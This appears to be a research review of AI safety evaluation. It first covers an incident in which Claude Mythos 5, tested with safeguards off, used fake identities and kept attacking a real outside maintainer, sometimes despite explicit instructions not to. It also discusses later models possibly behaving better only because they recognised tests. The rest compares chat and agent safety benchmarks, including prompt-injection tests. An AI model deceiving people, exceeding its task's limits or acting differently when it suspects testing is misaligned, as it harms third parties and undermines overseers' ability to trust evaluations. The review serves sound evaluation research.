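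Anthropic and the institute published their analyses on the same day in October, and they agree on the main points. The institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". The model kept finding bad arguments that its target was part of the simulation, which always favoured carrying on. Anthropic had already named motivated reasoning as a cause in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), along with a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

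Both also accept that the test conditions contributed to the behaviour. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the safeguards against cyber misuse, and it said its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Anthropic described a failure of operational security. The incident is therefore some evidence of how Mythos 5 behaves without those safeguards, but much weaker evidence of whether the safeguards on Anthropic's public models are adequate.

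In August the institute was not yet sure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). To investigate, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the task in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. After sixteen additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

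Mythos 5 would therefore have passed a framework based on its answers to questions but failed one based on its behavior during tasks. The wording of the question also affected the results. When the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in the main comparison said yes in situations where they often attacked anyway. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

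The institute then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was, and counted how often each model reached the final stage of an attack on an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Reached the final stage | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
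| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but mostly for different reasons. GPT-5.5 tended to give up because the attack looked too difficult, so it might fail another tester's version with an easier attack. Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed they were real.

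Anthropic had found Mythos 5 "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8 in its own behavioural tests, but in the institute's scenarios Mythos 5 reached the final stage more than seven times as often. Some of that gap may come from the set-up, because Opus 4.8 wrote so much that 153 of its 200 runs hit a length limit before they were due to end. Even if all 16 of Opus 4.8's completed attacks came from the other 47 runs, though, its rate in those runs would be 34%, well below Mythos 5's 60%.

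The two results are compatible because Anthropic was summarising many kinds of behaviour, and two models can be similar overall while differing greatly in one situation. Still, a reader of Anthropic's summary would not have predicted the institute's result. This case probably makes such differences look more common than they are, because the institute designed its scenarios after Mythos 5 had failed in just this way. Scenarios modelled on a failure by Opus 4.8 might have made Opus 4.8 look worse.

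The one reported conflict is over why Anthropic's later models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that the company and the institute differ over whether the cause was improved training or the models' realising that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues do not deny that training helped. They say that the later models suspected a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, and that their data cannot separate the two explanations. Both sides accept that the later models behaved better, but the cause matters for prediction because better training should carry over to another framework's tests, whereas good behaviour that depends on recognising a test may not.

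The agreement between the two accounts is weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had worked separately. In UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Järviniemi and colleagues describe Anthropic's analysis as independent, but they also write that the two teams worked closely together, discussed their findings and studied the same transcripts. The institute ran its simulations on its own version of Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic. The institute used Claude Opus 5 both to run the scenarios and to classify the results, although Opus 5 was one of the models under test. If Opus 5 tends to misjudge a certain kind of behaviour, its errors could affect all the institute's figures.

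The institute is also sharing the transcripts with METR for a separate review. Anthropic had used METR similarly a year earlier. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Anthropic's models to be very low but not fully negligible, and was published alongside METR's review. An outside reviewer can catch an interpretation that is too generous or too harsh, but is less likely to discover that the original testers asked the wrong questions unless it also runs its own tests.

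## Correlations among safety benchmarks for chat models

Joint exercises cover only a handful of models, too few to show whether models that pass one safety test generally pass another. Benchmarks that test a chat model with single prompts are cheap enough to run on dozens of models, although they produce scores rather than pass-or-fail results.

### Tests with the same label

Desai and colleagues collected one of the broadest sets of this kind, covering 53 models from 31 families. Of their 56 benchmarks, 17 test capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 test safety. Benchmark makers use inconsistent terms for what they measure, so the researchers gave tests with similar stated aims a common label. The safety labels include refusal (declining harmful requests), needless refusal (declining harmless ones), safety detection (recognising harmful text) and bias.

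Four benchmarks were dropped because the best model scored barely higher than the median one, and four more because their scores depended on the answer format. The instructions for bAbI, one of the latter four, required one-word answers, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words, such as "west north". Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52.

Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, capability tests with the same label ranked the models in similar orders. Safety tests with the same label agreed much less, with an average correlation 0.29 lower. The correlations varied most within refusal, safety detection and bias, where many were close to zero or negative. A model near the top on one bias test could be near the bottom on another. The gap in average correlation was 0.21 for models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for later ones, so old, weak models do not explain it.

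The capability tests had the opposite problem, because reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests as strongly as with each other. A model's score on one type predicts its score on the other, but the two labels may refer to the same ability.

### Whether one trait explains the answers

A ranking ignores which questions each model got right. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, uses that information. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model gives the safe answer to a test item is

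P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's trait, such as its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The item's difficulty, b, is the value of θ at which a model has an even chance of answering safely. Its discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance rises as θ increases. Three invented items show the effect:

| Item | Difficulty, b | Discrimination, a | Safer model, θ = 1 | Less safe model, θ = −1 |
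|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Sharp | 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |
| Difficult | 2 | 1 | 27% | 5% |

The sharp item separates these two models best. A statistical program estimates all the θ, a and b values together from the full table of which models passed which items.

Item response theory can separate models whose ordinary scores are nearly the same. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on Anthropic's Red Team benchmark, yet their estimated traits ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. On the 1,000 items used, a model scoring 0.957 fails 43 and one scoring 0.999 fails one, so differences near the top of the range depend on a small number of failures.

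Desai and colleagues used a simpler version, which gives every item the same discrimination, to check whether two benchmarks measure the same thing. For each pair, they hid a fifth of the answers and tried to predict which were correct, once using a single trait per model for both benchmarks and once using a separate trait for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two traits predict no better than one, the benchmarks may well measure the same thing.

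| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from using two traits |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| Two tests of needless refusal | 0.010 |
| A knowledge test and a reasoning test | 0.011 |
| Two capability tests with the same label | 0.012 |
| Two refusal tests | 0.021 |
| Two safety tests with the same label | 0.032 |
| A refusal test and a test of needless refusal | 0.062 |

The gains look small partly because much of the accuracy comes from knowing which items are difficult, and that helps both methods. The gain for safety tests with the same label is still more than 2.5 times the gain for capability tests.

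The large gain in the last row does not establish that refusal and needless refusal are separate traits. A single trait, such as strictness, could also produce the gain if it raised the refusal score and lowered the score on the needless-refusal test, because the one-trait version assumes that a higher θ improves both scores.

### Agreement that comes from the format

Scores on different tests may also correlate because the tests use the same answer format. Desai and colleagues examined this for reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, which use three formats: multiple choice, free text that must match a set answer, and free text that an AI grades. They compared every pair of benchmarks and estimated how much a shared format and a shared construct each contributed to the correlation. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for construct, so format was about twice as strong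 a predictor.

SG-Bench, which tests refusal, has free-answer and multiple-choice versions. The multiple-choice version ranked models more as other multiple-choice tests did than as other refusal tests did. Its correlation with a set of law-school admission questions was 0.50. The item-level check gave a less clear result, because separate traits for the multiple-choice version and the law-school questions predicted answers noticeably better than a single trait did.

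The evidence on format has a weakness. All but one of the refusal tests use an AI scorer, and none of the reasoning or comprehension tests do. When the researchers reduced format to whether a test uses an AI scorer, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for construct fell to about zero. But any two tests in this set that share an AI scorer are both refusal tests, so the analysis can barely distinguish the scorer's effect from the construct's. Separating them requires grading the same answers in different ways.

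The bias tests provide cleaner evidence because several of them report separate results for race and gender. If "gender bias" were a consistent trait, two benchmarks' gender scores should agree better than one benchmark's gender and race scores. Instead, the gender and race scores from the same benchmark agreed better, by an average of 0.72. Campbell and Fiske found the same pattern in the 1934 data on schoolchildren.

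### A bias test that tracks reasoning

BBQ is a widely used bias benchmark. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The choices are Maria, John and "not answerable". The last is correct because the text has no information about their strength. A model might answer "John" because it has learned a stereotype, or because its reading comprehension is poor and it picks a name.

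Here are two invented models that each answer 300 such questions:

| Model | Correct | Stereotyped answer | Opposite answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reader with a strong stereotype | 270 | 30 | 0 | 90% |
| Random guesser with no stereotype | 100 | 100 | 100 | 33% |

Every error the first model makes follows the stereotype, while the second model's errors favour neither side. The first model still ranks far higher on accuracy. That ranking has some justification, since the first model's users would see fewer stereotyped answers, but the difference in accuracy comes from reading skill. BBQ also has a separate bias score, which developers report less often.

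Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ's accuracy score belongs with bias tests or with reasoning tests. They took its average correlation with the reasoning benchmarks, ignoring signs, and subtracted its average correlation with the other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy fits better with reasoning. The same check on OR-Bench, a test of needless refusal, strongly favoured its existing label.

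The result matters because companies rely on BBQ. BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark score that Desai and colleagues found in the releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. If two companies' models both do well on BBQ, that may reflect how well the models reason, and a third company's test of biased decisions could give a different result.

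### Eight benchmarks and three factors

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks to look for the underlying traits. They used the two-parameter formula to estimate each model's trait on each benchmark. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores to look for a small number of latent factors that could produce the observed correlations among benchmarks.

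One factor explained 47% of the variation among models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. A single "safety" trait fitted the data badly. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

| Benchmark | Intended to test | Scorer | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | AI model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | AI model | Refusal strictness |
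| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | AI model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | AI model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Text matching | Contextual harm |
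| Health-ORSC | Handling harm that depends on context | Text matching | Contextual harm |

The third factor may reflect how the benchmarks are scored more than the harms they cover. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by matching text, and AdvBench's stated purpose is to test ordinary refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not raise this possibility, but they say they cannot cleanly decide between two factors and three, and that their names for the factors are not necessarily validated constructs. The finding that one factor is too few is much firmer, because a separate analysis of the individual answers also rejected a single factor.

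The next table converts their correlations into rough predictions about passing. It assumes that half of all models pass each test and that the traits follow a joint bell curve. The correlations are Pearson correlations between the estimated traits. If the traits were unrelated, the last column would be 50%.

| A model passes | The other test | Correlation | Chance it also passes the other test |
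|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | 0.89 | 85% |
| AdvBench | Health-ORSC | 0.58 | 70% |
| Do-Not-Answer | TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 67% |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | TruthfulQA | −0.56 | 31% |
| HarmBench or SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | −0.67 to −0.77 | 22–27% |

All of these are "safety" benchmarks, yet a pass on one can make a pass on another much more likely or much less likely.

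### Close copies and broad labels

The correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is compatible with the weak agreement that Desai and colleagues found among refusal tests, because they averaged over a varied group that included multiple-choice questions, jailbreaks and prompts in other languages. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are close to being two versions of one test, since both present harmful requests in free text and use AI scorers.

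The eight-benchmark study also contains evidence against the broad label. Five of its benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests, but they fall under three different factors. Knowing that two tests have the same stated purpose is therefore not enough to tell whether they are near-copies or have little in common.

Even one refusal benchmark can measure several traits. Stewart and colleagues analysed 81 models' answers to HarmBench using item response theory. They compared a version with a single trait against one with separate traits for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. On held-out answers, the single-trait version gave the actual outcome a typical probability of about 63%, and the three-trait version about 77%. A more flexible single-trait version reached about 72%, so some of the gain came from the first version's simplicity rather than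 from separating the traits.

How well results carry over between benchmarks can also depend on the type of harm. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared model rankings for the same type of harm across several benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.842 for fraud and deception but only 0.387 for hate, harassment and violence. Results on fraud would therefore carry over from one framework to another much better than results on hate.

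Privacy results can also depend on how a task is worded. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tests six ways of extracting invented personal details hidden in legal and medical documents. GPT-5 leaked none when the request looked like a database query, but it leaked the details in 93.4% of cases when asked to paraphrase the document. GPT-5 could therefore pass one privacy framework and fail another that used the same documents.

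### Averages that cancel

Some average scores combine tests that reward opposite behavior. Models score higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench by refusing, and on OR-Bench-Hard by answering. The three pairwise correlations between these tests are 0.89, −0.67 and −0.77, which average −0.18. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that all three tests measure strictness, raises the average correlation to 0.78. The average score is then a coherent measure, but a model can now raise it by refusing needlessly.

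Deniz and colleagues wrote new harmful prompts, many based on documented AI incidents, and compared 24 models' results on them with an existing leaderboard that averages nine safety tests. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was −0.016. This means about 49% of model pairs were in the same order in both rankings, about what chance would produce.

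Seven of the nine tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests. Their average score had a tau of 0.670 with the score on the new prompts, so about 84% of pairs of models were in the same order on both. The other two tests use software to flag offensive language in the model's output, and their scores correlated slightly negatively with those on the new prompts. Llama 3.3 70B scored 93.8% on the leaderboard and Qwen3.5-27B scored 85.6%, but on the new prompts Llama answered safely only 51.7% of the time and Qwen 99.1%.

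Mixing constructs does not always have this effect. For the ten models that HELM Safety also covers, HELM's overall score correlated with results on the new prompts (tau = 0.600), even though it includes BBQ, which was almost unrelated to them. Most of HELM's other tests correlated positively with the new prompts and outweighed BBQ. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but the comparison suggests that a suite's average predicts results on a new test when most of the suite's tests resemble it.

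### Refusal and needless refusal

A model that refuses more harmful requests often refuses more harmless ones as well. Suppose a model rates how dangerous each request looks from 0 to 100 and refuses anything above a cut-off. Ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 60 for harmful requests and 40 for harmless ones, and a standard deviation of 10 for both. With a cut-off of 50, the model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. Lowering the cut-off to 40 raises these figures to 98% and 50%.

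Models differ both in their cut-offs for refusing and in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If they differed only in their cut-offs, a better score on refusal would always mean a worse score on needless refusal. But if a model's ratings averaged 70 for harmful requests and 30 for harmless ones, a cut-off of 50 would make it refuse 98% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones, so it would do better on both tests.

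Three of the studies found mainly a trade-off, in which models that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report the strongest correlations between refusal scores and scores for avoiding needless refusal, at about −0.7. Desai and colleagues report an average of −0.42 over several tests of each kind. Deniz and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.836 between how often models handled harmful prompts safely and how often they refused harmless ones.

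The results for Deniz and colleagues' 24 models show what this means for passing. With an invented pass mark of 90% on both tests, the models divide like this:

| | Answers at least 90% of harmless prompts | Answers fewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles at least 90% of harmful prompts safely | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Handles fewer safely | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Total | 15 | 9 | 24 |

Of the 24 models, 62.5% pass the test of needless refusal. The pass rate on that test is 33% among models that pass the refusal test and 92% among those that fail it. Passing the refusal test therefore predicts a lower chance of passing the test of needless refusal. The sample is less varied than it looks, because five of the eight models that pass only the refusal test belong to the Qwen 3.5 family. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 are among the four models that pass both tests.

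One study, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), appears to contradict the trade-off. Across open-weight models, it found almost no correlation (−0.032) between how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it complies with harmful ones. A trade-off would make this correlation negative. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two failures are effectively independent. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, refusing 0.80% of harmless prompts and complying with 0.16% of harmful ones. Airavata, a small Indian model, did badly on both, refusing 40.70% of harmless prompts and complying with 11.70% of harmful ones.

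Airavata has a very large effect on this result, because no other model refused more than about 11% of the harmless prompts. In the published OR-Bench figures, removing Airavata moves the correlation to about −0.38, close to the average that Desai and colleagues found. Keeping Airavata but using ranks, which limit the effect of extreme values, gives about −0.32. With about twenty models, the true correlation could still be zero in either case. But the study is only weak evidence that there is no trade-off, though it is better evidence that individual models can avoid it.

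The trade-off may also be weakening. In Desai and colleagues' data, the correlation was −0.51 for models released before October 2024 and −0.30 for later ones. This would happen if developers were getting better at teaching models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The correlation was still negative for the later models, so a model could pass at a company that checks only whether models refuse harmful requests and fail at one that also penalises needless refusal.

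Tests of needless refusal do not always agree either. Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 1.56% of those in XSTest, which uses questions such as how to "kill" a computer process. Deniz and colleagues found that their own new set of harmless prompts had a rank correlation of 0.779 with OR-Bench but −0.246 with XSTest.

### Constructs with several parts

Two safety tests can both be good even if they correlate weakly. Desai and colleagues compare some safety constructs to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up scores for five signs, including heart rate and breathing. These signs need not rise and fall together, but each is still worth checking. Similarly, protecting personal data and refusing to help with fraud may both belong to "safety" even if models that are good at one are often poor at the other.

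Spagliardi and colleagues go further and call validating safety benchmarks against one another "ill-posed", because the benchmarks target different harms. This objection is strongest for broad labels such as "safety" or "bias". It is weaker for two tests of the same narrow behaviour, such as refusing direct requests for help with fraud, where strong disagreement between the results would need an explanation.

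The right response to a weak correlation depends on its cause. If a test is bad, its makers should fix or replace it. If the property being tested has several parts, a framework needs a separate check for each, and a buyer needs to know which parts a pass covers. In either case, a buyer can't assume that a model that passed one bias test would pass another.

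## Correlations among safety benchmarks for AI agents

An agent is a language model that can act through software tools and remember its earlier steps. A chat model that fails a safety test produces harmful text, which a filter can still block, but an agent that fails may already have sent an email or moved money.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks published between 2023 and early 2026. The two main studies of whether such tests agree used these five between them:

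| Benchmark | What it checks | Who or what scores it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, such as fraud, at a user's request | AI model following written criteria |
| InjecAgent | Whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in data | Fixed rule |
| AgentDojo | The same, during ordinary office, banking or travel tasks | Software that checks what the agent did |
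| ODCV-Bench | Whether an agent breaks legal or ethical rules to reach a performance target | Panel of AI models |
| R-Judge | Whether a model recognises unsafe conduct in the record of an agent's work | Comparison with set labels |

Security researchers call planted instructions "prompt injection". For example, a user asks an agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, but the article contains an instruction to send the colleague a suspicious link. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, counts the agent as hijacked if it completes the planted task.

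### Four rankings and one number

Li and colleagues compared twelve models on all of these benchmarks except R-Judge. They summarised the agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Calculating W starts with ranking the models on each test and adding up each model's ranks. Eleven models had scores on all four tests. If the tests agreed perfectly, the safest model's ranks would add up to 4, the next model's to 8, and so on up to 44. The more the tests disagreed, the closer the totals would be to their average of 24. W is the sum of the totals' squared distances from 24, divided by 1,760, which is the sum under perfect agreement.

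Li and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 0.10 (p = 0.94) across four tests and conclude that the rankings are essentially unrelated. But unrelated rankings give an average W of 1/m for m tests, or 0.25 here, because random ranks still produce some spread in the totals. The average rank correlation between pairs of tests is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), so a W of 0.10 corresponds to (0.4 − 1)/3, or −0.20.

At face value, the four tests disagree more than unrelated tests usually would. The average correlation among four rankings can't fall below −1/3, because two rankings that are both the reverse of a third must be identical to each other. The p-value is consistent with this reading, since unrelated rankings would give a W of at least 0.10 about 94% of the time.

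A negative average correlation could mean that models that are safer against one danger tend to be less safe against another. It could also mean that one test is scored in the opposite direction from the others.

### Checking the scores

On all four tests, a higher score is supposed to mean a less safe model. Three of the strongest models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, score 1.00 on AgentDojo, which would mean that every attack succeeded. Li and colleagues accept these scores and argue that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones.

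Other results on the same benchmark make that hard to believe. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, found that GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks of the usual kind, while about 42% succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B, a much weaker model. Li and colleagues report 55% for GPT-OSS-20B, which would mean that 45% of attacks succeeded if their column actually shows the share resisted.

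Li and colleagues' attack success column is probably reversed, though confirming this would require the original logs. They calculated attack success as 1 minus a score called "security". The documentation for one widely used version of the test, Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, describes that score inconsistently, as both whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal and the attack success rate. If the software reports attack success, subtracting it from 1 gives the rate at which the agent resisted attacks.

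Small samples are also a problem. Each model faced only 50 InjecAgent cases. Ten of the eleven models resisted all of them and the other, Grok 4.20, failed one, so the results barely distinguish the models. AgentHarm also used 50 tasks per model. Apart from Grok, the models scored between 0.04 and 0.20, and the 95% intervals for the lowest and highest of these scores overlap. ODCV-Bench, with 78 to 80 runs per model, separates the models better.

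Leaving out InjecAgent, the published scores give these rank correlations:

| Pair of tests | As published | AgentDojo reversed | Reversed, without Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm and AgentDojo | −0.32 | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.06 |
| AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench | −0.63 | +0.63 | +0.50 |
| Average | −0.22 | +0.41 | +0.21 |

For all four tests, the published scores give a W of 0.15, or 0.19 after correcting for ties, rather than 0.10. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises these figures to 0.45 and 0.56. The study is therefore poor evidence that agent-safety rankings are unrelated, and it points to moderate agreement if that column is reversed.

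Much of that agreement would come from Grok, which did worst on both AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and would also be the easiest model to hijack if the column were reversed. Among the other ten models, AgentHarm scores are almost unrelated to scores on the other two tests. Those two tests have a correlation of 0.50 with each other, but this is weak evidence, since two unrelated tests of ten models would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 14% of the time.

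### Three tests of the same 18 models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on each benchmark, using its official code and scorer. Eighteen models got scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Higher is safer in all three columns below. The R-Judge figure is the share of harmless records that the model labels as harmless.

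| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

The rank correlations are +0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, +0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm, for an average of about zero. Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the worst R-Judge score.

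With hypothetical pass marks of 0.70 for R-Judge, 0.80 for InjecAgent and 0.60 for AgentHarm, eight of the 18 models would pass R-Judge, nine would pass InjecAgent and ten would pass AgentHarm. Two models, o3-mini and Amazon's Nova-Lite, would pass all three, which is about as many as expected if the tests were unrelated (18 × 8/18 × 9/18 × 10/18 ≈ 2.2). Four of the ten models that pass AgentHarm would also pass InjecAgent, compared with half of all 18.

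The particular questions in each test are unlikely to explain the disagreement. When Wang and colleagues randomly split a test's questions in half, the two halves ranked the models very similarly. But they ran each model only once per test, so they could not measure how much scores vary from run to run.

Some scores also depend heavily on how the test handles failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave usable answers to only 116 of 300 InjecAgent items, and its score of 0.32 is based only on those. Its score would be 0.12 if every unusable answer counted as a successful attack, and 0.74 if every one counted as safe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so part of this small model's high score there may come from its limited ability to complete the tasks.

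### Correlations in small panels

When Wang and colleagues initially had results for only seven models, scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between recognising harmless conduct and refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

Seven models are too few to support such a finding. Two unrelated tests would give a correlation of at least 0.64, positive or negative, about one time in seven. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction. Comparing several pairs of tests on seven models is therefore likely to produce a strong correlation by chance.

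A panel of 18 models is better but still small. When two tests are unrelated, their correlation falls within about ±0.79 in 95% of panels of seven models, ±0.47 in panels of 18, and ±0.20 in panels of 100. The observed correlation of +0.02 rules out a strong trade-off like the one that first appeared, but the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.45 to +0.5. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gives estimates from −0.22 to +0.39.

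### A headline score that rewards always answering "unsafe"

R-Judge officially reports a score called F1, which combines two things: how many of the unsafe records a model catches, and how many of the records it flags really are unsafe. The formula is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The version that Wang and colleagues used has 571 records, 301 unsafe and 270 harmless. A program that always answers "unsafe" correctly flags all 301 unsafe records but also flags all 270 harmless ones, giving it an F1 of 602/872, or 0.690.

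| Judge | Unsafe records caught | Harmless records flagged | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "unsafe" | 301 (100%) | 270 (100%) | 0.690 | 0.50 |
| Invented cautious judge | 120 (40%) | 14 (5%) | 0.552 | 0.67 |
| o3-mini | About 55% | 3% | 0.702 | 0.76 |

The cautious judge clearly distinguishes unsafe records from harmless ones, since it is about eight times as likely to flag an unsafe one. Its F1 is still lower than the 0.690 scored by the program that gives every record the same answer without reading it, because correctly clearing a harmless record does not directly raise F1. Five of the 21 real models with valid results also scored below 0.690, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish unsafe records from harmless ones to some extent. Even o3-mini, which wrongly flagged the fewest harmless records, beat the program by only 0.012.

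Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on unsafe and harmless records, avoids this problem because giving every record the same answer always scores 0.50. On the same set of answers, a framework that required an F1 of 0.65 would pass the constant answer and fail the cautious judge, while one that required a balanced accuracy of 0.65 would do the opposite.

The F1 score for labeling every record unsafe also depends on the mix of records. It would be 0.95 if 90% of them were unsafe and 0.18 if 10% were. But this flaw in F1 doesn't explain why R-Judge and AgentHarm rank models differently, because they don't agree under balanced accuracy either. Their correlation is −0.29 using F1 and −0.09 using balanced accuracy.

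### Where agreement appears

AgentHarm results did correlate with those of one other test. Wang and colleagues gave models 50 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT set, each in three jailbreak versions. After adjustment for general knowledge, safety on those requests had a rank correlation of +0.72 with safety on AgentHarm across 19 models.

If half of all models passed each test, a correlation of 0.72 would mean that a model that passed one had about a 76% chance of passing the other. The 95% interval, which allows for similarities among models from the same developer, runs from 0.17 to 0.97, equivalent to a chance of about 55% to 92%. Two models had no usable AgentHarm score. Assuming that both would have done very well widens the interval to −0.22 to 0.90, which includes zero, so even this result is not secure.

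The agreement between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test makes sense because both measure compliance with harmful requests, AgentHarm in action and the jailbreak test in conversation. AgentHarm had a correlation of only +0.13 with whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional workplace scenarios. This fits Campbell and Fiske's criterion that tests of the same construct should agree more than tests of different ones. But OpenAI models scored both AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, which might explain some of their agreement.

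### Tests of the same attack

InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test resistance to planted instructions, so their results should agree, but neither study's data can show whether they do. Wang and colleagues had AgentDojo results for only five models, and nearly all the models in Li and colleagues' study had the same InjecAgent score.

Sakib and colleagues gave 13 models the same AgentDojo tasks with identical attacks, placed either in a tool's results or in its description. The two placements ranked the models' resistance to attack in ways that barely agreed: 35 of the 78 pairs of models changed order (Kendall's tau of about 0.10). Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 54.9% of the time in tool results but only 6.8% in descriptions. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 8.8% and 74.6%. If passing required a success rate below 10%, only Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 would pass on tool results, and both would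 fail on descriptions.

A safeguard can reduce one kind of attack without reducing another. On a smaller set of banking tasks with three models, repeating the user's request to the agent cut the success rate of attacks through tool results from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks through tool descriptions went from 51.1% to 54.6%. A filter that withheld some tools stopped both kinds, but the agents then completed only 27.1% of their ordinary tasks, down from 64.6%.

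Results also change with the attacker's goal. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded on the first try at most 2.2% of the time against each of seven models. When the attacks aimed for a wrong result close to what the user had asked for, success rates ranged from 3.4% to 16.4%. With a limit of 5%, all seven models would pass the first version, but only Claude Opus 5 would pass the second.

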